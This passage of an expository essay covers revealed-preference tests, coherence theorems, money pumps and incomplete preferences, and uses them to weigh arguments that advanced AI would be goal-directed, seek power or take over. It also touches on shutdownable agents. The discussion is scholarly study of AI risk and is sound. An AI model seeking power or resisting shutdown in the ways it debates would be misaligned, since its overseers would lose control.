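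Some budgets make it impossible for purchases to reveal a violation. Suppose the fruit shopper has $12 on one day and $20 on another, spends it all each day, and faces the same prices. With $20, the shopper could have afforded the $12 purchase, but with $12 the shopper couldn't have afforded the $20 one. The purchases can therefore reveal a preference only for the $20 purchase over the $12 one, so they can't form a cycle. The same is true whenever one budget lies wholly inside the other and the shopper spends all the money, even if the shopper chooses by rolling dice. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, explain that annual consumption data can have this weakness, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

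The budgets also determine what kind of cycle can appear in a record. When there are only two goods, any cycle of three or more purchases comes with a cycle of two, so checking pairs is enough. With more goods, a record can pass every pairwise check and still contain a longer cycle. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock show how to tell from prices and incomes alone whether this could happen.

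Whether a GARP violation is a mistake can depend on options outside the record. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a case where goods come only in whole units. Suppose a melon costs $3 and a pineapple $2, and a shopper with $3 buys the melon. The next day the prices are reversed, and the shopper, again with $3, buys the pineapple. These purchases violate GARP because the other fruit was cheaper each time. But a shopper who cares only about the number of fruits, and has no other use for the spare dollar, has lost nothing. If the shopper wanted rice, which comes in any quantity, and could have spent the dollar on it, both purchases were wasteful.

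### How often random choices would fail

If an agent passes a test, we need to know how hard the test was. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposed measuring this by how often random choices would fail. In the most widely used version, a shopper picks a random point on each budget line, with every point equally likely.

We can calculate this exactly for the two fruit budgets, which cross at 4 apples and 4 pears. A random purchase on Monday contains anywhere from 0 to 12 apples, and the shopper could also have afforded it on Tuesday only if it contains 4 or fewer, which has a 1/3 chance. By the same reasoning, there is a 1/3 chance that the shopper could have afforded Tuesday's purchase on Monday. A violation requires both, which has a 1/9 chance, so an agent that chooses at random would pass this test eight times out of nine.

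Larger tests can be much harder to pass by luck. Andreoni and colleagues apply Bronars's measure to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a stranger. Random choices would have violated GARP 75% of the time, while only 9% of the participants did. In the other, people chose among gambles in which a larger prize meant a smaller chance of winning it. Random choices would have violated GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of the participants did.

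The table converts these figures into strength of evidence. If a coherent agent always passes, a pass multiplies the odds that an agent is coherent rather than random by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of random choosers that fail.

| Menus in the record | Random choosers that fail | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} and {y, z} | 0% | 1 |
| Two budgets that never cross | 0% | 1 |
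| The two fruit budgets | 11% | 1.1 |
| All 3 pairs of three items | 25% | 1.3 |
| Experiment on sharing money | 75% | 4 |
| Experiment on gambles | 91% | 11 |
| All 45 pairs of ten items | more than 99.9999% | 9.7 million |

These numbers are based only on a comparison with random choice, and an agent can be incoherent in many other ways. When Echenique and colleagues simulated random purchases on their households' budgets, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP in a typical run, so the test was almost worthless by Bronars's measure. But 396 of the real households violated GARP.

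Andreoni and colleagues add that a test can miss incoherence if the budgets cross far from where people choose. They suggest building imaginary shoppers from real choices, for instance by combining one person's purchase on one budget with another person's purchase on the other. In their examples with two people and two budgets, these imaginary shoppers fail the test either 25% of the time or never, depending on where the two people chose, while random points on the same budgets fail about 12% of the time. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further and start by assuming that the shopper behaves randomly. On their test, a shopper counts as approximately maximising utility only if the purchases are more consistent than chance would explain.

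### From an experiment to the supermarket

Even an impressive result applies only to the menus tested. The odds of 9.7 million to one in the table are evidence that the agent ranks those ten items consistently, but not of how it would handle an eleventh item or a different kind of decision. To learn whether the consistency extends further, researchers have to observe the same agents both on the tested menus and outside them.

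In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. They also asked each customer to make 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The customers knew that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. For each setting, the researchers calculated how much they would have to shrink the customer's budgets to remove all violations of GARP, a figure that is 50% for the fruit shopper.

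The customers needed an average reduction of 5.9% in the experiment and 5.4% in the supermarket, so as a group they were about equally consistent in both places. But individual customers' scores in the two places were almost uncorrelated on all four measures of consistency that Chen and colleagues tried. In a further experiment with 302 customers, scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were somewhat correlated, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41.

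People may still have a general ability to choose consistently, despite this result. When Chen and colleagues compared customers' supermarket scores across different pairs of years, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19. Scores this unstable can't predict anything else well, so noise may hide a real connection. Even so, a good score on one set of menus didn't help forecast who would do well on the other.

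### A toy coherence theorem

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small theorem about coherence that needs neither the prices in shopping records nor the imaginary trader in the money pump index. In their setup, the world is in some state at each time step, and the agent's action determines the next state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state at every time. The agent cares only about which state the world is in at a final time T.

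If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. According to the theorem, the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

The proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from state S at time t. At the final time this is simply the value of S, and before that

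V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach in one step.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest V. So if the agent moves to A when it could have moved to B, A must be at least as valuable as B. If it starts somewhere else at the same time and moves to B when it could have moved to A, B must be at least as valuable as A. A and B must therefore be equally valuable, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them.

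Longer circles have the same effect. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an earlier post by Wentworth, an agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. This policy can be optimal only if all three are equally valuable. If enough equalities of this kind connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between all of them.

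If cycles of revealed preference don't connect all the final states, we can sort the states into groups of equal value. For any two groups, the policy's choices either reveal a preference for one over the other or don't constrain their ranking, because the agent never picks a state in one group when it could have had a state in the other. The preferences between groups contain no cycles, so we can rank the groups and give higher-ranked groups higher values. The policy is then optimal for these values, which aren't all equal.

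An agent can't choose one state over another if its option space never offers both together. Suppose a world has three states, A, B and C, and the agent's policy is to always stay where it is. If staying is the only possible move, the agent never chooses between final states, so the policy fits any values. The agent might love A and hate C, or the reverse.

If we now open paths in both directions between A and B, the agent stays in whichever of the two it is in, so it must value A and B equally. C can have any value. If we open paths between all three states and the agent still stays where it is, it must value all three equally. The agent behaves the same way in all three worlds, which differ only in the options it has.

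The result depends on which paths exist between states. If the path between A and B runs only from A to B, then staying in A reveals that A is at least as good as B, and no other choice contradicts this. If there are two-way paths between A and B and between B and C, but none between A and C, all three states must still be equally valuable, because A and C are each as valuable as B. So the theorem can force two states to be equal in value even if no single move chooses one over the other, as long as a chain of inconsistent choices connects them.

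A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out that every policy is coherent in a world where no two paths lead to the same state. Text is such a world if the state is the whole sequence of words so far, because each sequence can be reached in only one way. Any language model is then coherent, however it writes. We learn nothing useful about language models from this result, and it depends on treating the text itself, rather than its effects, as the outcome.

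The theorem is simplified in other ways too. It involves no uncertainty, since the agent always knows the current state and what each action will lead to. So unlike the complete class theorem, it can't derive probabilities from the agent's choices. The theorem also assumes that only the final state has value. If earlier states and actions can have value too, any policy is optimal for some set of values, because we can reward the agent at each step for whatever it does.

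The theorem concerns a complete policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. Someone who watches a person make a series of choices sees only one path through the possible states. Developers can observe more of a program's policy by restarting the program from any state they can construct and offering it a different menu each time. But there are far too many states to test more than a small sample.

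## How the description of outcomes decides what counts as incoherent

Whether an agent's choices are coherent depends on which outcomes count as the same. The taxi passenger's $150 is wasted only if returning to San Francisco after three rides counts as the same outcome as never having left. In the toy coherence theorem, any language model is coherent if each distinct text counts as a different outcome. An option space therefore needs a description of outcomes as well as a list of acts.

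### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely takes nothing rather than the last apple in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

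Let x be taking nothing, y taking one apple and z taking the other. The guest picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. The guest has made no mistake, but these choices break the standard axiom of choice theory that an agent who picks an option from a large menu must also find it acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. If we treat the choices as strict preferences, no ranking fits them, because the guest prefers x to y on the small menu and y to x on the large one.

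The rest of the menu can matter for reasons other than manners. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two more of Sen's examples. A reader who would buy the government's newspaper when others are on sale might boycott it once the government has banned the rest. Someone who would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance might stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine.

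The guest learns from the offer of cocaine that the house is not drug-free. Suppose the guest values tea in a drug-free house at 10, staying at home at 6, and tea in a house with cocaine at 0. A guest who is 90% sure that the house is drug-free expects 9 from accepting an invitation to tea, and goes. After the offer of cocaine, that probability is zero, so the guest expects 0 from tea and stays at home. The guest maximises expected utility both times, and the choices look inconsistent only if we count tea in either house as the same outcome.

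Similarly, in the usual reply to the apple example, taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different outcomes, and the guest ranks taking nothing between them. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees with Sen that we must look beyond choices to judge whether they are consistent, but sees this as a reason to keep standard utility theory, which we need to explain people's actions by their intentions.

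Bossert and Suzumura keep the same outcomes but change the list of acts. They represent a norm as a list of menus, each paired with an option that the norm forbids on that menu. A choice then only has to be at least as good as the permitted alternatives. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, a guest who takes nothing when only one apple is left reveals no dislike of apples, because taking nothing was the only permitted option.

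Either method can explain too much. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restrictions on what a norm may forbid, though they don't claim that every norm is desirable. If we assume that an agent follows a norm forbidding everything it didn't choose, any record of choices counts as coherent. We therefore need evidence for the norm besides the choices it is meant to explain, such as what the guest says about table manners.

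### When every difference counts

John Broome's example of Maurice, which Filipović (2024) examines in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how much redescribing outcomes can change what counts as incoherent. Maurice's preferences are circular, but his reasons for them make sense. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains.

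We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Maurice most prefers staying at home without being a coward, then going to Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates some of these investments when certain others are on offer. We can split Herb's outcomes too, into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". He ranks one of these at the top and the other at the bottom, so his preferences are no longer circular.

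The same relabelling works for any agent. Ten items form 45 pairs, and we can treat each pair as a menu and label each item with the menu it appears on. This gives 90 outcomes, each on only one menu, so no choices can contradict each other. Random choosers almost always failed this test before the relabelling, but now every agent passes, so we learn nothing about an agent from its passing.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice makes staying at home worse, Maurice's two outcomes are different. Herb can't defend his preferences this way, because the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else the broker offered. This rule gives transitivity some content again, but it means we can no longer judge rationality by consistency alone, because we first need to know which preferences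 are reasonable.

Filipović objects that this is often unclear. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. To decide whether his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, we need to know whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, which is what we were trying to find out. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred doesn't. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

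Broome's rule has another problem when it is used to forecast what an AI system will do. The rule concerns what it is rational to care about, but a forecaster needs to know what the system does care about, which may be something no sensible person would value. We can sometimes find out by adding options. For example, before the dinner guest chooses, we could offer to put a second apple in the basket for a small fee. A polite guest who likes apples has a reason to pay, but a guest who chooses at random does not.

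Like the taxi passenger, Herb will pay to go in a circle: he will pay a broker to swap his Fiat shares for Volkswagen, then Renault, then Fiat again. He only wants a high return, so the fees are a loss by his own standard, however we describe the shares.

If Maurice starts with a plan to stay at home, he will pay to go mountaineering, and then pay again to switch to Rome. But he may well refuse to switch from Rome back to staying at home, because if he counts everything he has turned down, he would be at home as a coward, which is the outcome he likes least. So the finer description of his outcomes helps us predict where he will stop.

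### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a similar problem for the argument about advanced AI. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum per step. So it maximises this utility function whatever it does, even if it is a robot that only twitches.

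The construction needs a small change if an agent's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose the robot breaks down after ten twitches, but would have lasted 1,000 steps if it had spent the third step tightening a screw. Adding up the scores gives 10 for what it did and 999 for the alternative, so its actual behaviour doesn't maximise the total. We can fix this by giving a score of 1 to the complete history that the robot's behaviour produces, and 0 to every other history.

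Shah concluded that an agent can be coherent without being goal-directed, that is, without behaving as if to bring about some result. A set of motors connected to a random number generator won't protect its power supply. If it breaks down at noon, the utility function that fits its behaviour gives the highest score to breaking down at noon. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to prevent breakdowns and secure more energy. Both maximise a utility function, but the claim that utility maximisers seek power is plausible only for the second.

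The same applies to the common worry that an AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 or 0 to each complete history, and its designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The worst result of this mistake is a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense for a function that scores the world by a broad feature that has been specified wrongly.

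Shah also imagined an AI system in a world without chance that it can predict perfectly. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, so in that world they require little more than transitivity. If advanced AI would be dangerous there too, the danger must come from something other than the axioms, since it would be very strange if transitive preferences alone led a system to take over the world.

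None of this shows that advanced AI will be safe. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but he treats this as a prediction about what people will do, not something a theorem can prove. Omohundro, for example, assumes from the start that his chess robot has a goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replies to Shah that coherence still creates a pressure towards having goals, which is a claim about how systems change over time.

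### Snapshots and histories

If any behaviour fits some utility function over complete histories, we might require the agent's utilities to depend on less than the complete history. Ngo compares two ways to define outcomes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. The first treats each outcome as a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at one moment. The agent is then coherent if we can give every state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value, including the value of later states. The second treats each outcome as a world-trajectory, the whole course of the universe from beginning to end.

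Suppose the taxi passenger makes ten choices, each time staying put or riding to one of the other two cities. There are three cities to end up in, but 59,049 possible journeys. If each journey has its own utility, we can explain the circular trip by saying the passenger likes going in circles. Yudkowsky presents such trips as a clear case of incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have whole trajectories in mind.

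But many ordinary goals depend on more than a snapshot. Ngo imagines an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot shows whether the author succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting virtuously also care about how things came about. As Ngo points out, no coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about snapshots.

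Another problem is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. After three taxi rides, the passenger is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburnt. If all these details count as part of the outcome, the passenger never faces the same outcome twice, and no series of choices can reveal a contradiction. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that they are being inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

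Ngo later added that an agent's beliefs give an observer even more freedom in explaining its choices. Perhaps the passenger was sure each time that the next taxi would lead to a fortune. If we allow strange enough beliefs, we can explain any finite series of choices.

In his essay, Ngo recommends giving up formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour and talking about goal-directedness instead, though he admits that goal-directedness is a subjective notion. In a note added to the original version, he says he is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful, but he stands by the essay's general argument.

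I think these doubts are justified, because there are many useful descriptions between a snapshot and a complete history. Suppose the taxi passenger also wrote the thousand-year book. We could describe each outcome by the passenger's city, the money left, and whether someone has read the book in every year so far. The last item concerns the past, so it isn't part of a snapshot, but it adds only a yes or no. This description lets us express the passenger's goal and still count the circular trip as a waste, because the passenger ends up in the same city with $150 less, without gaining any readers. Ngo is right that the theorems don't determine which description to use, but some descriptions are still useful.

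### Resources and distant goals

Wentworth and Lorell make a related reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They argue that the useful question is whether a system maximises utility "over some specific stuff", such as the state of the world at a later time, rather than whether it maximises some utility function over anything at all.

For example, if an agent wants only a high bank balance at the end of December, paying in March to end up back where it started is a waste. But if we let it value its March actions for their own sake, any behaviour can again count as coherent. Coherence is therefore most informative when the agent's goals concern outcomes far removed from the choices we are examining.

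Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. We can create any field by placing charges in the right positions, so we learn nothing from a field's shape alone. But in empty space, the laws of physics allow only certain fields, and we can check whether a field is one of them without knowing where the charges are. Similarly, we can check an agent's choices for consistency at a distance from its goals without knowing exactly what those goals are.

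Assumptions about resources can also make coherence testable. A bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and if we assume that it swims only to get more energy, we can predict that it won't swim in circles that use energy and yield nothing. If this prediction turned out to be false, we would learn something about the bacterium or the evolution that shaped it. If we instead assumed a utility function that rewards whatever movements the bacterium makes, nothing it did could prove us wrong.

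A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that if we specify in advance which outcomes the agent cares about, we assume most of what coherence theorems are meant to prove. I think the objection is correct but doesn't refute the theorem. Shah asked what we can infer about a system from its intelligence alone, and the answer is very little. Wentworth and Lorell show what we can infer once we also know what the system's goals are about. Shah accepts that coherence theorems have content in such cases. An argument for AI risk therefore needs evidence that advanced systems will care mostly about results beyond their own immediate actions.

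The process that produces a system may provide some of this evidence. One suggestion, made in reply to Ngo, is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish them. Nothing is likely to select for one sequence of random twitches over another, so both count as the same outcome, and no utility function can favour the sequence the robot happened to produce. This makes the prediction of coherence informative again, but the prediction now depends on facts about training and selection.

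In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposes a different way to rule out empty explanations. Under this proposal, a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. Most people would predict a strong chess program better by asking which moves help it win than by working through its code by hand. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the consequences that the robot in fact produces would be much longer and no more accurate.

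Fernandez's measure shows what is wrong with the utility function that rewards whatever an agent does. We can write that function down only after we know the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't help us predict anything. But the measure depends partly on the observer. Shah replied to Fernandez that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, even though those laptops pose no imminent threat of taking over the world. Fernandez also defines goal-directedness by the shortest program that predicts a system, which depends much less on the observer. But to find that program, we may already need to know how the system would behave in the situations we are worried about.

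Fernandez adds that we should expect most systems more intelligent than us to be easiest to predict by treating them as utility maximisers, or something close to that, but leaves the argument for later. So the proposal clarifies what a dangerous kind of coherence would look like, but doesn't show that advanced AI will have it.

### More acts and more differences

Coherence depends on which acts are available and on which differences between outcomes count. Adding menus, as we saw, can reveal a contradiction but can't remove one. Splitting an outcome into several can remove a contradiction. It can't create one, because if a utility function fit the agent's choices before the split, it still fits when we give each new outcome the old outcome's utility.

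The taxi passenger shows both effects.

| Rides available | Each outcome is a city and a sum of money | Each outcome is a whole journey |
|---|---|---|
| None between San Jose and San Francisco | Coherent | Coherent |
| Between every pair of cities | Incoherent | Coherent |

An engineer who checks an AI system's records for waste should decide which differences between outcomes count before looking at the results. Suppose a system writes a piece of software, deletes it and writes the same software again. If the engineer counts only the finished software and the computing time, the system has wasted time. If the engineer also counts what the system learned along the way, it may have wasted nothing. But an engineer who adds a new difference every time the system seems to have made a mistake will never find one.

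People sometimes mix up the two effects when they argue about markets. Wentworth argues that a market can be impossible to money-pump without maximising any utility function. Suppose Alice values a pepper as much as two mushrooms, and Bob values a mushroom as much as two peppers. A stranger offers to swap peppers and mushrooms one for one, in either direction. The market will trade mushrooms for peppers if Alice owns everything in it, and peppers for mushrooms if Bob does. Someone who looks only at the market's total stocks will conclude that its preferences have reversed.

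Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied that this is the wrong set of outcomes. Alice having a pepper is a different outcome from Bob having one, and a market can reasonably treat the two differently. Once we describe each outcome by who owns what, the contradiction disappears.

Wentworth then gave an example that this description doesn't resolve. Suppose the market can accept a trade only if both Alice and Bob agree. One trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

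The market makes this mistake because of the options available to it. Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both trades and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, so that each of them gained one. This works only if they can transfer peppers to each other and agree on a fair division. Even without such transfers, they could agree beforehand to accept certain trades, if each is equally likely to be the one who benefits and the gains are much larger than the losses. But if Alice and Bob can't make any agreement, they will refuse both trades, and redescribing the outcomes won't get them the two peppers.

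## Money pumps against agents that plan ahead or bind themselves

Alice and Bob miss out on two peppers because they can't make an agreement. A single agent making several choices in a row can have a similar problem if it can't settle its later choices in advance. If it can, its options include whole plans as well as single moves, and fewer money pumps work against it.

We can draw a money pump as a decision tree, in which each branching point is a choice or a chance event and each path ends in an outcome. Some agents treat every choice as if it were their last. Others use backward induction, predicting what they would choose at the end of the tree and working back to the present. An agent may also use resolute choice, which means picking a whole plan at the start and keeping to it even if it would later prefer to do something else. An agent that can't do this can sometimes get the same result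 with a lock or a contract, if one is available.

### The Allais switch

In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais described choices among gambles that many people find natural but that violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky turns a simple version of these choices into a money pump in his essay on coherent decisions. The agent in his example prefers $1 million for sure (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B), but also prefers a 9% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 10% chance of $1 million (2A).

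No utility function fits both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. Preferring 1A requires 1 > 0.9v, so v < 10/9, but preferring 2B requires 0.09v > 0.1, so v > 10/9.

A single game can combine both choices. A random draw ends the game 90% of the time, leaving the agent with nothing. If the game continues, the agent gets $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the draw, A therefore amounts to gamble 2A and B to gamble 2B. The switch starts at A, and the agent can pay a penny to move it before the draw and another penny to move it afterwards.

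| How the agent chooses | Before the draw | If the game continues | What it gets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | Pays to move the switch to B | Pays to move it back to A | A 10% chance of $1 million, minus one or two cents |
| By predicting its later choice | Leaves the switch at A | Leaves it at A | A 10% chance of $1 million |
| By holding to a plan | Pays to move the switch to B | Leaves it at B | A 9% chance of $5 million, minus one cent |

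The agent that chooses one move at a time loses one cent if the game ends early and two cents if it continues, though it would have won the same prize without touching the switch. Planning doesn't help an agent that can't keep to its plan. If it moves the switch to B intending to leave it there but then changes its mind, it also loses two cents.

The agent that predicts its later choice sees that the first penny would be wasted, so it doesn't pay it and loses no money. But it ends up with 2A, although it prefers 2B. Whether it has wasted anything depends on whether "move the switch to B and leave it there" is one of its options. This agent would pay for a lock that held the switch at B, whereas an expected utility maximiser in the same game would never pay to remove one of its own later choices.

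An agent that can stick to a plan doesn't need the lock. But if the game continues, it has to take a 90% chance of $5 million even though it would by then prefer the sure $1 million.

### Circular preferences and foresight

Foresight also defeats the simplest version of the taxi money pump. Suppose the passenger knows that they will be offered exactly three rides, from San Francisco to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco. They would accept the last ride, so accepting the second means ending up in San Francisco. They would rather stay in Berkeley, so they will refuse the second ride. They therefore pay $50 for the first ride and stay in Berkeley, which they prefer to keeping the $50 and staying in San Francisco.

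But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rearranges the offers so that a passenger with foresight loses money too. Suppose the passenger is in San Francisco and will receive up to three offers, which stop once the passenger accepts one.

1. Pay $50 to stay in San Francisco.
2. Take a free ride to San Jose.
3. Take a free ride to Berkeley.

If the passenger reaches the last offer, they will accept it, because they prefer Berkeley to San Francisco. Refusing the ride to San Jose therefore means ending up in Berkeley, and they prefer San Jose, so they would take that ride. This means that refusing the first offer leads to San Jose, and they would rather pay $50 to stay in San Francisco. They pay, although they could have stayed for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson also describes a longer decision tree in which an agent like this pays more than $1,000,000.

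One might object that the free stay wasn't available, because the passenger couldn't make their later self refuse the ride to Berkeley. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given the passenger's preferences, but blames the preferences. The passenger can't count on their later self because the preferences are circular.

A resolute passenger could plan to refuse all three offers and stay for free. Gustafsson assumes that rational agents don't choose this way, because what is rational at any point depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. This assumption is called Decision-Tree Separability. It implies that an earlier plan gives the passenger no reason to refuse Berkeley when the offer comes, and they strictly prefer to accept.

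### Must preferences be complete?

The dispute that matters most for AI is about completeness. Suppose a charity director can fund programmes that teach people to read or programmes that help people reach sixty. The director thinks helping one person reach sixty is worth between half and twice as much as teaching one person to read, but has no exact rate in mind. They prefer one programme to another only if it is better at every rate in this range.

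Helping ten people reach sixty is then worth as much as teaching between 5 and 20 people to read. The director has no preference between helping ten people reach sixty and teaching ten people to read, and still has none if the reading programme grows to eleven people. This is a preferential gap, because an indifferent director would prefer the reading programme once it grew to eleven people.

Programme A teaches eleven people to read, A-minus teaches ten, and B helps ten people reach the age of sixty. The director starts with A and can swap it for B, then either keep B or swap it for A-minus. They have no preference between A and B, or between B and A-minus, so they may make both swaps. If they do, one fewer person learns to read and nobody gains anything.

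The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a tree of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it to argue that rational preferences must be complete. But the director's preferences allow the loss without forcing it, because the director could equally well keep A or stop at B.

Gustafsson therefore offers a stronger version that relies on a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent shouldn't enter a situation where it might make itself worse off and can't end up better off. It's not clear why an agent should accept this principle, since it could enter the situation and choose well.

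### A rule for agents with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who comments online as EJT, argues that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and still avoid such losses if it never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, a director who has swapped A for B must keep B when offered A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. The director has no preference between B and A-minus, so keeping B doesn't go against their preferences.

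Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers it will receive, and that it uses backward induction. Under these assumptions, the rule never makes the agent act against a preference. Suppose the agent turns down X and goes on to a choice between Y and Z. Because it looks ahead, it would do this only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both options would be worse than X, so the agent wouldn't have turned X down.

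The taxi passenger can't escape so easily. To stay in San Francisco for free, they have to refuse Berkeley, which they strictly prefer.

Thornley's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability. A director choosing between B and A-minus may take either if this is the first choice, but only B after turning down A. Some philosophers consider it irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this matters little for artificial agents. If developers can train a system to make a plan and stick to it, money pumps give the system no reason to fill its preference gaps.

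If this is right, the opening premise of the argument about advanced AI is false, because the director never has to follow a dominated strategy in a tree of known offers, even though no utility function fits their preferences. The problem also affects the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that preferences are complete.

It can be hard for an observer to tell that an agent has gaps in its preferences. Suppose the director swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved version of B. A utility maximiser who likes A best could also do this, because the swaps are free, although Thornley says that complete preferences rule it out. Gaps are easier to detect if we can repeat the choices from the start. If the director chooses at random between A and B, and at random between A-minus and B, but always picks A over A-minus, no utility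 function fits, because it would have to give A and A-minus the same utility as B while giving A more than A-minus.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops Thornley's argument formally. Petersen proves that an agent's preferences can't force it into a sure loss if no cycle of its "at least as good" comparisons includes a strict preference. This is also Richter's condition for a consistent record of choices. When all outcomes are certain, the result holds even for an agent that never looks ahead.

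The agent needs a further rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, to avoid losses that its preferences merely allow. Of the plans that are acceptable now, the agent chooses one that none of the others beat earlier in the tree. Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never settles for a plan worse than another available plan. The result holds for finite trees of any size, and with backward induction it also covers chance events whose probabilities depend on what the agent plans to do later.

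Petersen also asks whether a long series of choices would gradually fill in the agent's gaps. If no new options appear, none of the gaps close. If the agent meets options it had never conceived of, some may close, but its choice between some options will always remain open.

### Contracts between subagents

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives a reason to expect agents to fill the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth had earlier treated any unexploitable agent with gaps as a committee of utility maximisers, like the market of Alice and Bob. Soares's reply implies that the committee's members would make contracts that complete its preferences. More generally, an agent with gaps would tend to bind or modify itself in ways that fill them.

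For example, suppose the charity director will receive one of two letters tomorrow, with equal probability. One offers to help three more people reach sixty if the director gives up teaching two people to read. The other offers to teach three more people to read if the director gives up helping two people reach sixty. The first offer is worth between −0.5 and 4 readers, depending on the exchange rate, and the second between −1 and 2. So the director has no preference between accepting and refusing either one.

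A director who refuses every swap they don't clearly prefer will refuse both. But if they promise today to accept whichever offer arrives, they can expect to gain

1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 0.5

readers, and the same number of people reaching sixty. This is better at every exchange rate. The director therefore has a reason to sign a contract today that binds them to accept. They will then act as if helping one person reach sixty were worth between 2/3 and 3/2 of a reader, which is a narrower range than the one they started with.

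Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this loss, because the director hasn't turned anything down before the letter arrives. Petersen's rule does, because it compares whole plans, and the plan to refuse both offers is worse than the plan to accept both. Accepting only the first offer and accepting only the second are each the best plan at some exchange rate in the director's range, but refusing both isn't best at any rate.

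So the director can avoid waste without changing their preferences, as long as they can choose a plan and keep to it. Thornley concludes that such an agent has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Critics reply that choosing the plan fills them in practice, because from then on the director behaves just like someone with an exact exchange rate. Petersen likens the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. If it faced the same choice again, it might go to the water.

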